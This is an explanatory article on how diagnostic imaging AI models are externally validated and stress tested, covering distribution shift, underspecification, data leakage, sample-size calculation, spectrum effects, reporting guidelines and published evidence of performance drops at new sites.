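# Stress testing and external validation of diagnostic imaging AI before clinical use

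## What diagnostic image models are and why an ordinary test set is not enough

A diagnostic image model is a computer program that estimates from a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a retinal scan or a photograph of a mole, whether the patient has a particular disease. Most are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Since the mid-2010s, many research groups have reported models that match specialists on images similar to their training examples, but these models often do worse at a hospital that supplied none of those examples. External validation and stress testing are the main ways to find this out before patients depend on the output. External validation tests the finished, unchanged model on patients from a source not used in its development. A stress test deliberately changes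 one condition, such as the scanner or the lighting, to see whether the output remains reliable.

### From scan to probability

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical diagnostic image model, built by DeepMind with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system takes in a three-dimensional scan of the retina made with near-infrared light. One network assigns each point of the scan to one of 15 classes of tissue, disease sign or image fault. A second network uses the resulting map to estimate the probability of each of several diseases and to suggest one of four referral options, ranging from "urgent" to "observation only". Many other models compute probabilities directly from the pixels, without making a map first.

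Training needs images with known answers. For each image the model produces a probability p, and the label y is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. A loss function turns the mismatch into a penalty. A common one is the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The penalty is close to zero when p is close to y, and it grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The training program repeatedly goes through the whole collection, adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. The model can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the penalty, even one unrelated to disease, such as a hospital's text marker.

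Developers usually split their labelled images into three sets, as Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) explain in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They use the training set to fit the model's weights, the validation set to monitor progress and guard against memorisation, and the test set only once training is over. (The word "validation" often causes confusion, since in medicine it means checking a finished product.) When the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, they form an internal test set. De Fauw and colleagues trained their second network on 14,884 scans from 7,621 patients and tested the system on 997 other patients. Their reference standard, the best available evidence of the true diagnosis, came from each patient's later clinical records. The system made 55 wrong referral decisions, an error rate of 5.5%. The two best of eight human experts, working from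 the scan alone, had error rates of 6.7% and 6.8%.

### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A clinic needs a decision, and the model supplies a number. The decision threshold is the score above which a case counts as positive. Take 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and some fixed threshold:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above threshold | 90 | 90 | 180 |
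| Score below threshold | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who score above the threshold, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients who score below it, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease, here only 90 of 180, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 cases classified correctly, here 90%, but a program that called every patient healthy would have the same accuracy.

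This happens with real products too. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults* reports how software developed on adult chest X-rays performed on 2,273 X-rays of children. Accuracy was 87.5%, but sensitivity was 67.2%, so the software missed about a third of the abnormal cases.

Lowering the threshold catches more disease and raises more false alarms. To judge a model apart from any one threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. It has a simpler reading as well. Pair each of the 100 diseased patients with each of the 900 healthy ones, which makes 90,000 pairs, and count how often the diseased patient has the higher score, with ties counting half:

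AUC = P(diseased score > healthy score) + ½ P(the two are equal)

An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but sensitivity at the old threshold could fall sharply. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, warn that clinicians may wrongly take an acceptable AUC as a sign that a model is ready for use.

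### How the data can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Castro and colleagues classify these shifts by which step in producing the data has changed. They write Z for the patient's real anatomy, X for the image of it and Y for the label.

In acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image, so P(X|Z) changes. De Fauw and colleagues trained their system on scans from Topcon machines. On scans of 116 patients from a Heidelberg Engineering machine, its referral error rate rose from 5.5% to 46.6%. The first network had mistaken the unfamiliar appearance of the tissue for extra retinal layers. The team then added 152 scans from the new machine to that network's training data and left the diagnostic network unchanged, which cut the error rate to 3.4%. The diagnostic network was therefore sound, and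 the problem lay entirely in how the first network interpreted the images. It is hard to predict how much a new machine will raise the error rate. On 61 scans from a Zeiss device, the original system's error rate was 16.4%.

Population shift means that the patients' bodies differ, which is a change in P(Z). Children are the clearest case. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a 2026 review, includes a comparison by Hardie of two programs that look for lung nodules on CT scans, MONAI and FlyerScan. MONAI detected 95.5% of nodules in adults but 53.1% in children, while FlyerScan detected 83.9% in adults and 68.4% in children. The likely reason for the drop is that the children's nodules were smaller, averaging 5.4 mm across compared with 11.0 mm in adults. Anyone who chose between the programs by their adult scores would have picked the worse one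 for children. A model can still work in a new population. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* found a commercial adult tool clinically acceptable in children, though it did better at ages 7 to 14 than at 2 to 6.

A change in how common the disease is, P(Y), is called prevalence shift. Its main effect is on the positive predictive value, which depends on the prevalence π as well as on the model:

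PPV = (sensitivity × π) / (sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports how many cases were malignant in three collections of mammograms: 36 of 78 in the test set from Duke University, 27 of 103 at Emory University and 447 of 449 in a set from the company iCAD. A model with the 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the table above would have a predictive value of 89% at Duke, 76% at Emory and 8% in a screening clinic where one woman in a hundred has cancer. The iCAD set has only two benign cases, which is too few to estimate specificity.

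The meaning of a label can change, so that the same image would be labelled differently in two places. Castro and colleagues call this annotation shift, as when health centres use different grading scales. The label "enlarged heart" also depends on age, because doctors accept a higher ratio of heart width to chest width in children than in adults. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for enlarged hearts on four adult X-ray collections and ran them on healthy children aged 10 or younger. False-positive rates were higher in younger children, with a correlation of −0.928 between age and false-positive rate. All the children came from one hospital in Vietnam, so equipment might explain part of the difference from adults, but it cannot easily explain a trend with age within that hospital. Matching the contrast of the images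 did not remove the problem either. This is also a population shift, because children's hearts really are different from adults'.

The last kind concerns diseases absent from the training data. A model trained to separate melanomas from ordinary moles has only two possible answers, and it must divide its confidence between them for any image. Young and colleagues gave such a model images of two skin conditions it had not been trained on, actinic keratosis and seborrhoeic keratosis. Its confidence in melanoma was about as high for these images as for real melanomas. This is easier to excuse for actinic keratosis, which can turn into cancer, than for seborrhoeic keratosis, which is harmless. The problem was general at the time. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia and colleagues, 2022) examined the 25 best algorithms from a 2019 international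 competition. On images from categories missing from the training data, 47.1% of the algorithms' answers were malignant diagnoses.

Castro and colleagues also describe manifestation shift, in which the same disease alters the anatomy differently in two groups. In practice, the different kinds of shift occur together. Their example is a prostate cancer model developed on high-resolution scans of mostly younger men and then used on older men imaged with weaker scanners. If image quality was correlated with age in the training data, the model might learn that image quality predicts cancer.

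### Why the internal score cannot show any of this

A random split puts the same scanners, age groups and labelling habits in both the training and test sets. The split is meant to catch a model that has merely memorised its training images, and it does this well, but it doesn't measure how the model performs under conditions missing from the test set. If every scan comes from a Topcon machine, the score will be the same whether or not the model works on scans from a Heidelberg machine.

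Testing on more patients from the same source does not show how a model will perform elsewhere. The 5.5% error rate at Moorfields came from 997 patients, which gives a standard error of √(0.055 × 0.945 / 997), about 0.7 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 4.1% to 6.9%. On the other scanner, the error rate was 46.6%. The interval is valid, but it covers only the chance variation in which patients from that one source landed in the test set. Ten thousand such patients would have produced a tighter interval around the same number. *Machine learning for medical imaging* therefore advises that test data must match the population where the model will work, and that a random part of the original pool is no substitute.

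A test set from the same source as the training data can't even show whether performance will rise or fall on images from elsewhere. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one maker's machines and tested them on another's. Performance fell in one case and rose when the two makers were swapped.

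### Underspecification

The problems described so far come from the data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that the training procedure has a separate problem, which remains even when the data have no obvious defect.

Their argument starts from the fact that training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, determines some of the initial weights and the order in which the images arrive. Two runs with different seeds end with different weights. In a large network, many settings of the weights do equally well on the internal test set, and the training procedure doesn't favor any one of them. These settings may rely on different features of the image. As long as those features occur together, as they do in the training data, nobody can tell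 the models apart. When the features stop occurring together, because of a new camera or patient group, the models give different results. Nothing in the procedure ensures that the model will work on the new camera, so whether it does is partly a matter of luck.

This claim is easy to test by training several models that differ only in the random seed, then comparing the spread of their scores on the ordinary test set with the spread on a stress test. If the spread is much larger on the stress test, the training procedure does not determine how a model behaves under that stress. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes this experiment on everyday photographs. Fifty networks had nearly equal accuracy on clean images. On pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded copies, the spread in accuracy was in some cases orders of magnitude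 larger, and a model that did well on one kind of damage did not necessarily do well on another.

The medical experiments followed the same plan. In one, the researchers trained several models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease caused by diabetes, changing only the seed. They then scored each model on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUCs varied more on the new camera than one would expect from the standard tests.

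They also trained a set of models to recognise common skin conditions from photographs, again changing only the random seed, and scored them separately by skin type. Overall accuracy was stable from model to model, but accuracy within skin types varied more. This evidence is weaker because trained laypeople estimated the skin types from photographs and may have misclassified some patients.

These were research models from 2020, and later work has looked at individual patients as well. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image, 50 for each pairing of dataset and network design, and varied only the initial weights of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the best in their group. Yet models in the same group gave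 different answers for some patients, even on ordinary internal test data with no shift, so similar overall performance does not guarantee that a patient would get the same diagnosis from each model. The share of images with differing answers ranged from 1.2% for one set of blood-cell models to 50% for one set of breast-ultrasound models. This is a strict criterion, since an image counts if just one of the 50 models gives a different answer. The lack of statistical differences also partly reflects small test sets. In one breast-ultrasound group, accuracies differed by up to 16 points without reaching significance.

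The general size of the effect remains unclear. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) collected published figures in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* and found that the AUC typically varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.024. Those figures come from test sets of fewer than 200 cases. Sanchez and colleagues expect less variation overall with larger sets, though perhaps not within subgroups, and they say that a proper large-scale experiment is still missing. *MVC-Bench* (2026) found that in some newer medical models, which combine images and text, the reliability of the stated probabilities also shifted noticeably between seeds.

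A test result applies to the particular set of weights that was tested. If a company retrains its model, even with the same code and the same images, it has a new model, and the old result on a new camera may not carry over.

### External validation and stress testing

An internal test measures whether the model works on new patients from the same source, while external validation measures how well the finished model works on real patients somewhere else. The great advantage of external validation is that it includes every difference between the two places at once, even those nobody thought of, but it does not explain a poor result. In the breast-mass study, performance dropped at the new sites, and all five of the shifts that Castro and colleagues describe were relevant there. The researchers could list these possible causes but could not say how much each one contributed.

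A stress test has a narrower purpose, which is to check whether a model's output holds when one specific thing changes. The retinal scanner experiment comes close to the ideal. The patients attended the same hospital, only the scanner differed, and retraining just the image-reading part of the model restored its performance, so the change of scanner was almost certainly the cause. But a model can pass every stress test its developers thought of and still fail under a condition they didn't test.

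People use the terms "stress testing" and "external validation" in different ways. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* notes a lack of consensus on what stress testing includes, and D'Amour and Heller say that medicine calls tests like theirs "external validation". The two overlap when the changed condition is real, as with photographs from a new camera.

But real images that differ in only one respect are scarce. Stammel and colleagues started from a public collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. To isolate the effect of scanner and sex, they matched comparison groups on age and the share of pneumonia cases. For women X-rayed on one manufacturer's machines, this left 910 images, 65 of which showed pneumonia.

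## How an external validation study is designed

A team might want to know whether a finished lung-cancer model for chest X-rays will work at a hospital that supplied none of its training images. In the basic study, the team runs the model on X-rays from that hospital's patients, finds out which patients really had cancer, and compares the model's results with those diagnoses. The study can go wrong in several ways, many of which make the model look better than it is.

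### Setting up the study

The team starts by freezing the model. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) rules out refitting it to the new data. For an image model, freezing applies to the weights, the software that crops and rescales each X-ray, and the version number if the model runs on a company's server. When De Fauw and colleagues retrained part of their retinal system on scans from the unfamiliar machine, they created a new model, whose low error rate did not apply to the original.

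The decision threshold has to be frozen too. If the team picks whichever threshold works best on the new hospital's patients, it is choosing the threshold using the same data meant to test it. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) point out in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* that a threshold chosen by a purely statistical criterion would differ in another sample from the same population. Adjusting the threshold to a new site can be sensible, but the team then needs to test the adjusted threshold on further patients.

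The researchers next choose the site and the dates. Riley and colleagues recommend data that represent the patients and the setting where the model will be used, and observe that most researchers use whatever data are convenient. One of their examples is UK Biobank, a large British research collection restricted to people aged 40 to 69. A good result there would not show how well the model performs on 80-year-olds, and many lung-cancer patients are that old. The dates should also leave time for follow-up, because some cancers that nobody saw on the first X-ray are found only months later.

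Within those dates, the team includes every patient who meets the entry criteria instead of picking suitable cases. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* recommends doing this prospectively, by enrolling new patients into a study designed for the purpose. Taking consecutive patients from an archive is cheaper, but the study then depends on what the hospital recorded. Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 papers from 2015 to 2019 and found that 98% were retrospective, meaning they used existing data.

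The reference standard needs at least as much care as the model. PROBAST, a checklist for judging the risk of bias in prediction studies, includes questions about whether researchers established the outcome in a similar way for everyone, whether they did so without knowing the information used for the prediction, and whether the time between collecting that information and establishing the outcome was appropriate. The previous section's example of 1,000 invented patients, in which the model found 90 of 100 diseased patients, shows why the first question matters. If only patients with a positive result had a biopsy, the 10 missed cases would be counted as healthy, and sensitivity would appear to be 90 out of 90.

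A weak reference standard can also lower a good model's score. Of the papers that Kelly and colleagues reviewed, 66% used the radiologist's report as the reference standard and only 9% used a pathology result. If the report describes the same X-ray that the model reads, a tumour the radiologist missed counts as healthy tissue, and a model that finds it is scored as having made a false positive.

Before anyone runs the model, the team writes down the main measure, the threshold, the number of patients and its plan for unreadable images. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, warn that researchers who dislike the result from one random split of their data may split it again until they get a result they like. Researchers using an outside dataset may be similarly tempted, for example to drop a scanner's images after seeing that the model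 scored poorly on them. Publishing a dated plan lets readers notice such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

Finally, each result needs a confidence interval. Whittle and colleagues note that authors rarely give one for measures such as sensitivity and predictive value. If some patients have several X-rays, the calculation should treat the patient as the unit, because images of the same patient are not independent.

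### What counts as external

Temporal validation tests a model on patients from a later period at the same hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* counts this as external validation, although a strict definition would require a new source of patients. Temporal validation tests whether performance has drifted, for example because the hospital changed its referral rules. But most of the equipment, staff and labelling habits stay the same, and *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, ranks it as a weak form of external validation.

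A second hospital usually changes more, though how much depends on the hospital. Two sites in one group may share scanners, imaging protocols and even radiologists. A hospital in another country is likely to differ in equipment and in which other diseases are common. Where tuberculosis is widespread, for instance, the scans given to a lung-cancer model will contain many more scars that resemble tumours.

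Riley and colleagues distinguish two purposes of external validation. Testing a model on patients much like those in its training data checks reproducibility, while testing it in a different population or setting checks transportability. They advise researchers to measure how similar the validation patients are to the training patients and to state which purpose the study serves. This is good advice because "externally validated" can describe either kind of test, and a reader who plans to use a model in another country needs a test of transportability.

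Developers with data from many hospitals can also use internal-external cross-validation. They leave out one hospital, train on the rest, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each hospital. Collins and colleagues describe a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate. Its developers left out each of nine UK regions in turn, and the AUC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. The method is an efficient way to see how much performance varies between places. But each round trains a new model, so the method tests the training procedure rather than the final model. The final model still needs its own test, given how much models trained the same way can differ on a new camera.

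Who runs the study matters separately from where it takes place, because a company can test its own model in five countries and still decide which results to publish. Collins and colleagues think publication bias is almost certain in this field, because developers have little reason to report poor results and journals are reluctant to publish validation studies. The effect can be large even if every study is conducted honestly. Suppose ten teams each test a model with a true sensitivity of 90% on 139 cancer patients. By chance alone, the best of the ten results will be about 94%, and if only that team publishes, readers will see a sensitivity of 94%.

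Independent investigators can correct this if they have access to the model, but companies often refuse access for commercial reasons. Collins and Altman independently tested the Framingham score, a formula for the risk of heart disease that Britain's health-guidance body recommended at the time. They found that it overestimated risk in men of all ages.

### How independence fails

A test set may overlap with the training data even when the two look separate, most often because one patient supplies many images. A retinal scan, for example, consists of many thin slices, and neighbouring slices look almost the same. If a researcher assigns slices to the training and test sets at random, the test set will contain near-copies of training images.

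Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, trained one network design on public scan collections and compared its accuracy when the scans were split into training and test sets by image or by person. On a retinal collection with 15 people in each of three groups, accuracy was 90% when split by image and 60% when split by person. On a collection of breast-tissue scans, the difference was only about four percentage points, perhaps because that task was easier.

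A popular collection of retinal images comes already divided into training and test sets. In one version, the two sets overlapped by 92%. A network's accuracy was 91% on the supplied split and 67% on a proper split. Many researchers used that version without changing the split, so their published accuracies are probably too high as well.

The same mistake is common elsewhere. *MalariaNet* describes a public set of 27,558 blood cell images cropped from about 200 patients' slides. Researchers usually split it at random by cell, although every file name contains the slide's identifier. Most of the colorectal cancer studies surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence for Colorectal Cancer Diagnosis* did not report whether they had split their data by patient.

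These faults of internal tests can also affect external tests that use public datasets. New public datasets often include images from older ones, so a team may train on one dataset, test on another and call the result external without realising that some images are in both. BRISC2025, a set of 6,000 brain MRI images drawn from several public sources, has no patient identifiers and no record of which source each image came from, so nobody can check directly for such an overlap.

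Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance*, estimated how training images that look nearly identical to test images affect results on BRISC2025. They used software to find and remove these near-copies. For comparison, they built training sets of the same size, with the same mix of tumour types and viewing angles, in which near-copies replaced some of the other images. Over five random seeds, accuracy averaged 96.5% without the near-copies and was 2.6 percentage points higher with them. Sensitivity for meningioma, one of the tumour types, rose by 7.5 points.

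The full effect of overlap in this dataset is probably larger than 2.6 points, because screening by appearance is a poor substitute for patient identifiers. When Huang and colleagues tried their screening method on images with known patient identities, it found only 5.8% of the same-patient pairs. It also raised false alarms, flagging near-duplicates for 60% of the test images in a collection properly split by patient.

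Foundation models make it harder to tell whether a test is independent of the training data. A company trains these large models on a vast general collection of images, often with text, and other developers then adapt them to particular tasks. If the company doesn't publish a list of the training data, any image that was ever on the internet may have been included. A hospital team could adapt such a model using only its own X-rays, test it on a well-known public dataset, and have no way of knowing whether the company had already trained the model on those images. The safest course is to test on images that have never left the hospital, or that the hospital took after the model's training ended.

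Repeated use makes a public dataset less suitable for external validation, even if the dataset was never in the training data. If a developer tests twenty versions of a model on it and keeps the best, the dataset has influenced the choice of model and is no longer fully external.

### How many patients the study needs

The sensitivity measured in a study is a proportion, and chance moves it around the true value. For a proportion p measured on n patients, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. If d is the largest acceptable distance from the estimate to either end of the interval, solving for n gives

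n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / d²

For an expected sensitivity of 0.90, to within 0.05, n = 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so the team needs 139 patients. All of them must have the disease, because healthy patients contribute nothing to sensitivity. In a consecutive series, the total is therefore 139 divided by the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Total for ±0.05 (139 diseased) | Total for ±0.025 (554 diseased) |
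|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,390 | 5,540 |
| 2% | 6,950 | 27,700 |
| 0.5% | 27,800 | 110,800 |

Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of patients needed. Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely than sensitivity at 2% prevalence, because 6,950 patients would include about 6,811 without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 0.90 to within 0.007. The same sample would include 139 diseased patients on average, but roughly half of such studies would end up with fewer, so it's safer to keep recruiting until there are enough diseased patients.

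A margin of 0.05 each way matches the advice of Whittle and colleagues, who suggest a total interval width of no more than 0.1. They add that the simple formula is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. For example, if a model finds 20 cancers out of 20, the formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. The Agresti-Coull interval instead adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before calculating, and gives roughly 80% to 100%.

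Few researchers used to make such a calculation. Only 5% of the papers Kelly and colleagues reviewed mentioned one. The median sample size was 460 patients, which at 2% prevalence would include about nine with the disease.

A study large enough to estimate sensitivity may be too small to estimate other measures of performance. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, recommend calculating the number of patients needed separately for the AUC, for two measures of calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and what happens) and, where the model will guide decisions, for its net benefit to patients. The largest of these numbers is the minimum size of the study. In their example, the covid-19 deterioration model, which uses clinical measurements instead of images, estimating the AUC required 347 patients. Estimating the calibration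 slope, which measures whether the stated probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough, required 949, of whom about 408 would deteriorate.

An older rule of thumb is to include 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, which in this case means 233 patients. Riley and colleagues simulated studies of 233 and 949 patients for a model whose probabilities were exactly right. The share of patients who deteriorated at a given predicted probability varied between studies by 20 to 25 percentage points over most of the range with 233 patients, and by 5 to 15 points with 949. A study that followed the older rule could easily have led researchers to reject a good model or accept a bad one.

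In that example 43% of patients deteriorated, whereas most diseases that doctors screen for are rare. *P-POSSUM Falls Short*, a study of complications after ovarian cancer surgery, applied the method to outcomes of different frequency. For an AUC of 0.7, it arrived at 416 patients when half had the outcome, 1,538 at 20% and 18,839 at 2%. The last figure comes from the ratio of observed to predicted cases. With prevalence π and SE as the target standard error of the ratio's logarithm, the formula is

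N = (1 − π) / (π × SE²)

At π = 0.02 and SE = 0.051, this gives a sample size of about 18,800, nearly three times the number needed for sensitivity alone. A product that shows doctors only "positive" or "negative" less obviously needs this precision. Whittle and colleagues disagree, and want the sensitivity calculation to be used only in addition to the calibration one.

All these formulas require planners to guess the prevalence and the model's performance in advance. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* extends the method so that planners can enter a range of plausible values. A team that plans to use an existing dataset can instead enter its number of patients and calculate how wide the intervals will be. This calculation takes minutes and can show that a dataset isn't worth buying.

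### Spectrum effects

Examining 27,800 people to find 139 cancers costs much more than taking 139 known cancers from hospital records and adding a convenient group of healthy people. Such an enriched sample needn't distort sensitivity if the cancers are a random sample of those the clinic sees, but often they aren't. The measured sensitivity and specificity then change with the mix of easy and hard cases, which is called a spectrum effect.

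Suppose a model detects 95% of advanced cancers and 70% of early ones, and 30% of the cancers in the clinic are advanced. Its sensitivity in the clinic is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 70% = 77.5%. Hospital records of confirmed cancers may contain mostly advanced disease, and if 80% of the test cases are advanced, the same model scores 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. A larger sample will not correct this bias, which comes from the mix of cases and is called a spectrum effect. MONAI's poor results on children's smaller lung nodules are probably another example. A test set of cancers that radiologists had missed would probably have the opposite bias and make the model look worse than it is.

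Healthy controls can also make the test too easy. Clinicians have to distinguish lung cancer from pneumonia, old scars and harmless nodules. If a model correctly clears 98% of people with normal lungs but only 80% of people with another lung disease, its specificity is 89% in a clinic where the cancer-free patients are half of each kind. A test against healthy volunteers would give 98%. It would also raise the AUC, because the cancer images would be compared only with images that are easy to tell from them.

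Leaving out poor images can also inflate a model's reported sensitivity. If 10 of 100 cancer patients have blurred or badly positioned X-rays and the model finds 81 of the other 90, a paper that drops those 10 can report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the model found only 81 of the 100 patients with cancer. Patients who are very ill or can't hold their breath are more likely to have poor images, so the excluded patients aren't a random sample. It is better to decide beforehand how an unreadable image will count, for instance as a referral to a radiologist, and to report how many there were.

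A consecutive series avoids these problems by including every patient who comes in. When the disease is too rare for that, a team can take every cancer case from a fixed period and a random sample of the other patients from the same clinic, then weight the results to match the true proportions. Reporting sensitivity separately for early and advanced disease also lets readers work out the figure for their own mix of patients.

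### What authors have to report

Readers can judge these choices only if the paper describes them. Three reporting guidelines cover most diagnostic imaging studies. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy and was published in September 2025, according to the EQUATOR Network's register entry, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (2025). TRIPOD+AI is for studies that develop or test prediction models. CLAIM, the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (2020), is specific to imaging.

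According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, STARD-AI adds items on data sources, image labelling and processing, external evaluation and fairness between patient groups. TRIPOD+AI similarly adds items on data management, validation and reproducibility. Under the original TRIPOD, authors were already expected to explain how they arrived at their sample size. Under CLAIM, authors should state whether they separated the training and test data by image, patient or institution, which bears directly on leakage.

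Compliance with the CLAIM checklist is mediocre. *Adherence to the Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Koçak, Köse and colleagues, 2025) combined earlier reviews that had scored papers against the checklist's original 42 items. Across 421 papers, the median paper reported 68% of the items that applied to it, and one in ten reported less than half. At least half of the papers omitted each of 11 items. Compliance was higher in papers published after the checklist appeared than in earlier ones, but showed no clear upward trend from 2020 onwards.

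These scores are somewhat subjective, because readers disagree about whether a vague sentence satisfies an item. Only 3 of the 28 reviews with several readers measured how well the readers agreed. The scores also reflect only what authors reported. A paper that states it split its data by image satisfies the CLAIM item, even though its accuracy figure is unreliable.

All of the papers came too early to show whether STARD-AI will do better. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* says that STARD-AI's length could be an obstacle, and that its effect depends on whether researchers, journals and regulators adopt it.

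## How diagnostic models have performed on outside data

Most diagnostic imaging models score lower on patients from a new source than on their internal test set. The typical loss is a few percentage points, but roughly a quarter of published models lose ten or more. These figures are hard to interpret because a model's score also depends on the patients and the comparison.

### What the reviews found

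Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, searched for studies from January 2015 to April 2021 that tested a model on outside images. They found 83 studies covering 86 models. Of these models, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data than on the internal test. Performance fell by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 models (49%), which the reviewers call a modest decrease. These include 21 models (24% of the total) whose performance fell by at least 0.10, which they call substantial.

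Even a modest decrease in AUC can matter. If a model's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90, it will score the healthy patient above the diseased one twice as often, in 10% of healthy-diseased pairs instead of 5%.

Kelly and colleagues reviewed 535 radiology papers and could directly compare internal and external results in 77 of them. Performance fell by 6% on average on external data, with individual results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

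The two reviews leave different impressions mainly because they summarise similar results differently. In Kelly and colleagues' review, 17 of the 77 studies (22%) reported a loss of more than 10%, close to the 24% in the other review. An average hides a small group of large losses. For example, if 60 models lost 3% each and 17 lost 17% each, the average loss would be about 6%. Counting how many models did worse overstates small losses, since a loss of 0.001 counts as much as a loss of 0.3.

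The reviews also cover different kinds of model. Yu and colleagues covered only diagnosis, whereas 39% of the papers in Kelly and colleagues' collection dealt with outlining an organ or a tumour. Researchers usually score an outline by its overlap with an expert's, so the 6% average probably mixes overlap scores with AUCs and accuracies. Yu and colleagues also had mixed measures and did not pool their results into one average.

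Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger drop in performance on outside data and found none. According to Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, they had expected models trained on more images, or on images from more hospitals, to hold up better, as earlier research had suggested, but neither made a statistically significant difference. The review could easily have missed a real effect because it covered only 86 models, spread over many diseases and types of scan. Still, a large training set is not enough to show that a model will work elsewhere.

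Both reviews describe models that are now more than five years old. Later reviews are narrower, and their results are mixed. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review on an eye cancer, found three external validations, and none showed a serious drop in AUC. The AUCs went from 0.864 to 0.931, from 0.885 to 0.880 and from 0.849 to 0.861. In the third, the model's predicted probabilities were less accurate at the new site even though the AUC rose slightly.

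*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* compares brain scans with other kinds of data. One model trained on a public collection of brain scans was 96.4% accurate internally and 98.2% accurate on scans from a hospital in Jammu, India. A model that used voice recordings fell from an AUC of 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers. Another that used handwriting and movement fell from about 82% accuracy to between 38% and 65% when its developers left out one language at a time. Speech and handwriting vary with language, so scans may well transfer better, but a few studies of each kind aren't enough to establish that.

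Many newer papers still don't report results that can be compared. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, Fahad, Sadib and colleagues (2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that most of the high accuracies came from internal tests, while the studies reported losses on outside data inconsistently. The review *Artificial intelligence, explainable deep learning, and generative models for osteoporosis* found comparable AUCs in only eight of 58 studies. The median internal AUC was 0.94, but the reviewers warn against ranking models by such figures because some studies tested internally and others externally.

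Part of the disagreement is over what "external" means. Abdullah, Marziali and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning-based breast cancer diagnosis in breast MRI*, reserve "external testing" for tests by an independent third party, and use "external dataset" to describe where the images came from. Shea, Wesolowski and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world assessment of a deep learning neural network algorithm*, say that none of more than 30 studies of prostate MRI algorithms since a well-known competition used truly external images. They must be using a strict definition, because other researchers had tested a prostate model on scans from outside hospitals by 2024.

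### Commercial products on the same patients

A hospital choosing a product learns little from reviews in which each model was tested on different patients. It needs several products tested on the same images by someone who doesn't sell any of them.

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee and colleagues tested seven diabetic retinopathy algorithms from five companies on 311,604 retinal photographs of 23,724 US veterans, including poor-quality images. Measured against the veterans' health service's original readings, sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%. Some of this spread reflects different thresholds, but hospitals buy products with the threshold already set, so the differences still matter to them. On a smaller set that experts regraded, most of the algorithms did no better than the health service's graders. Two had higher sensitivity than the graders,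 and one matched them on both sensitivity and specificity.

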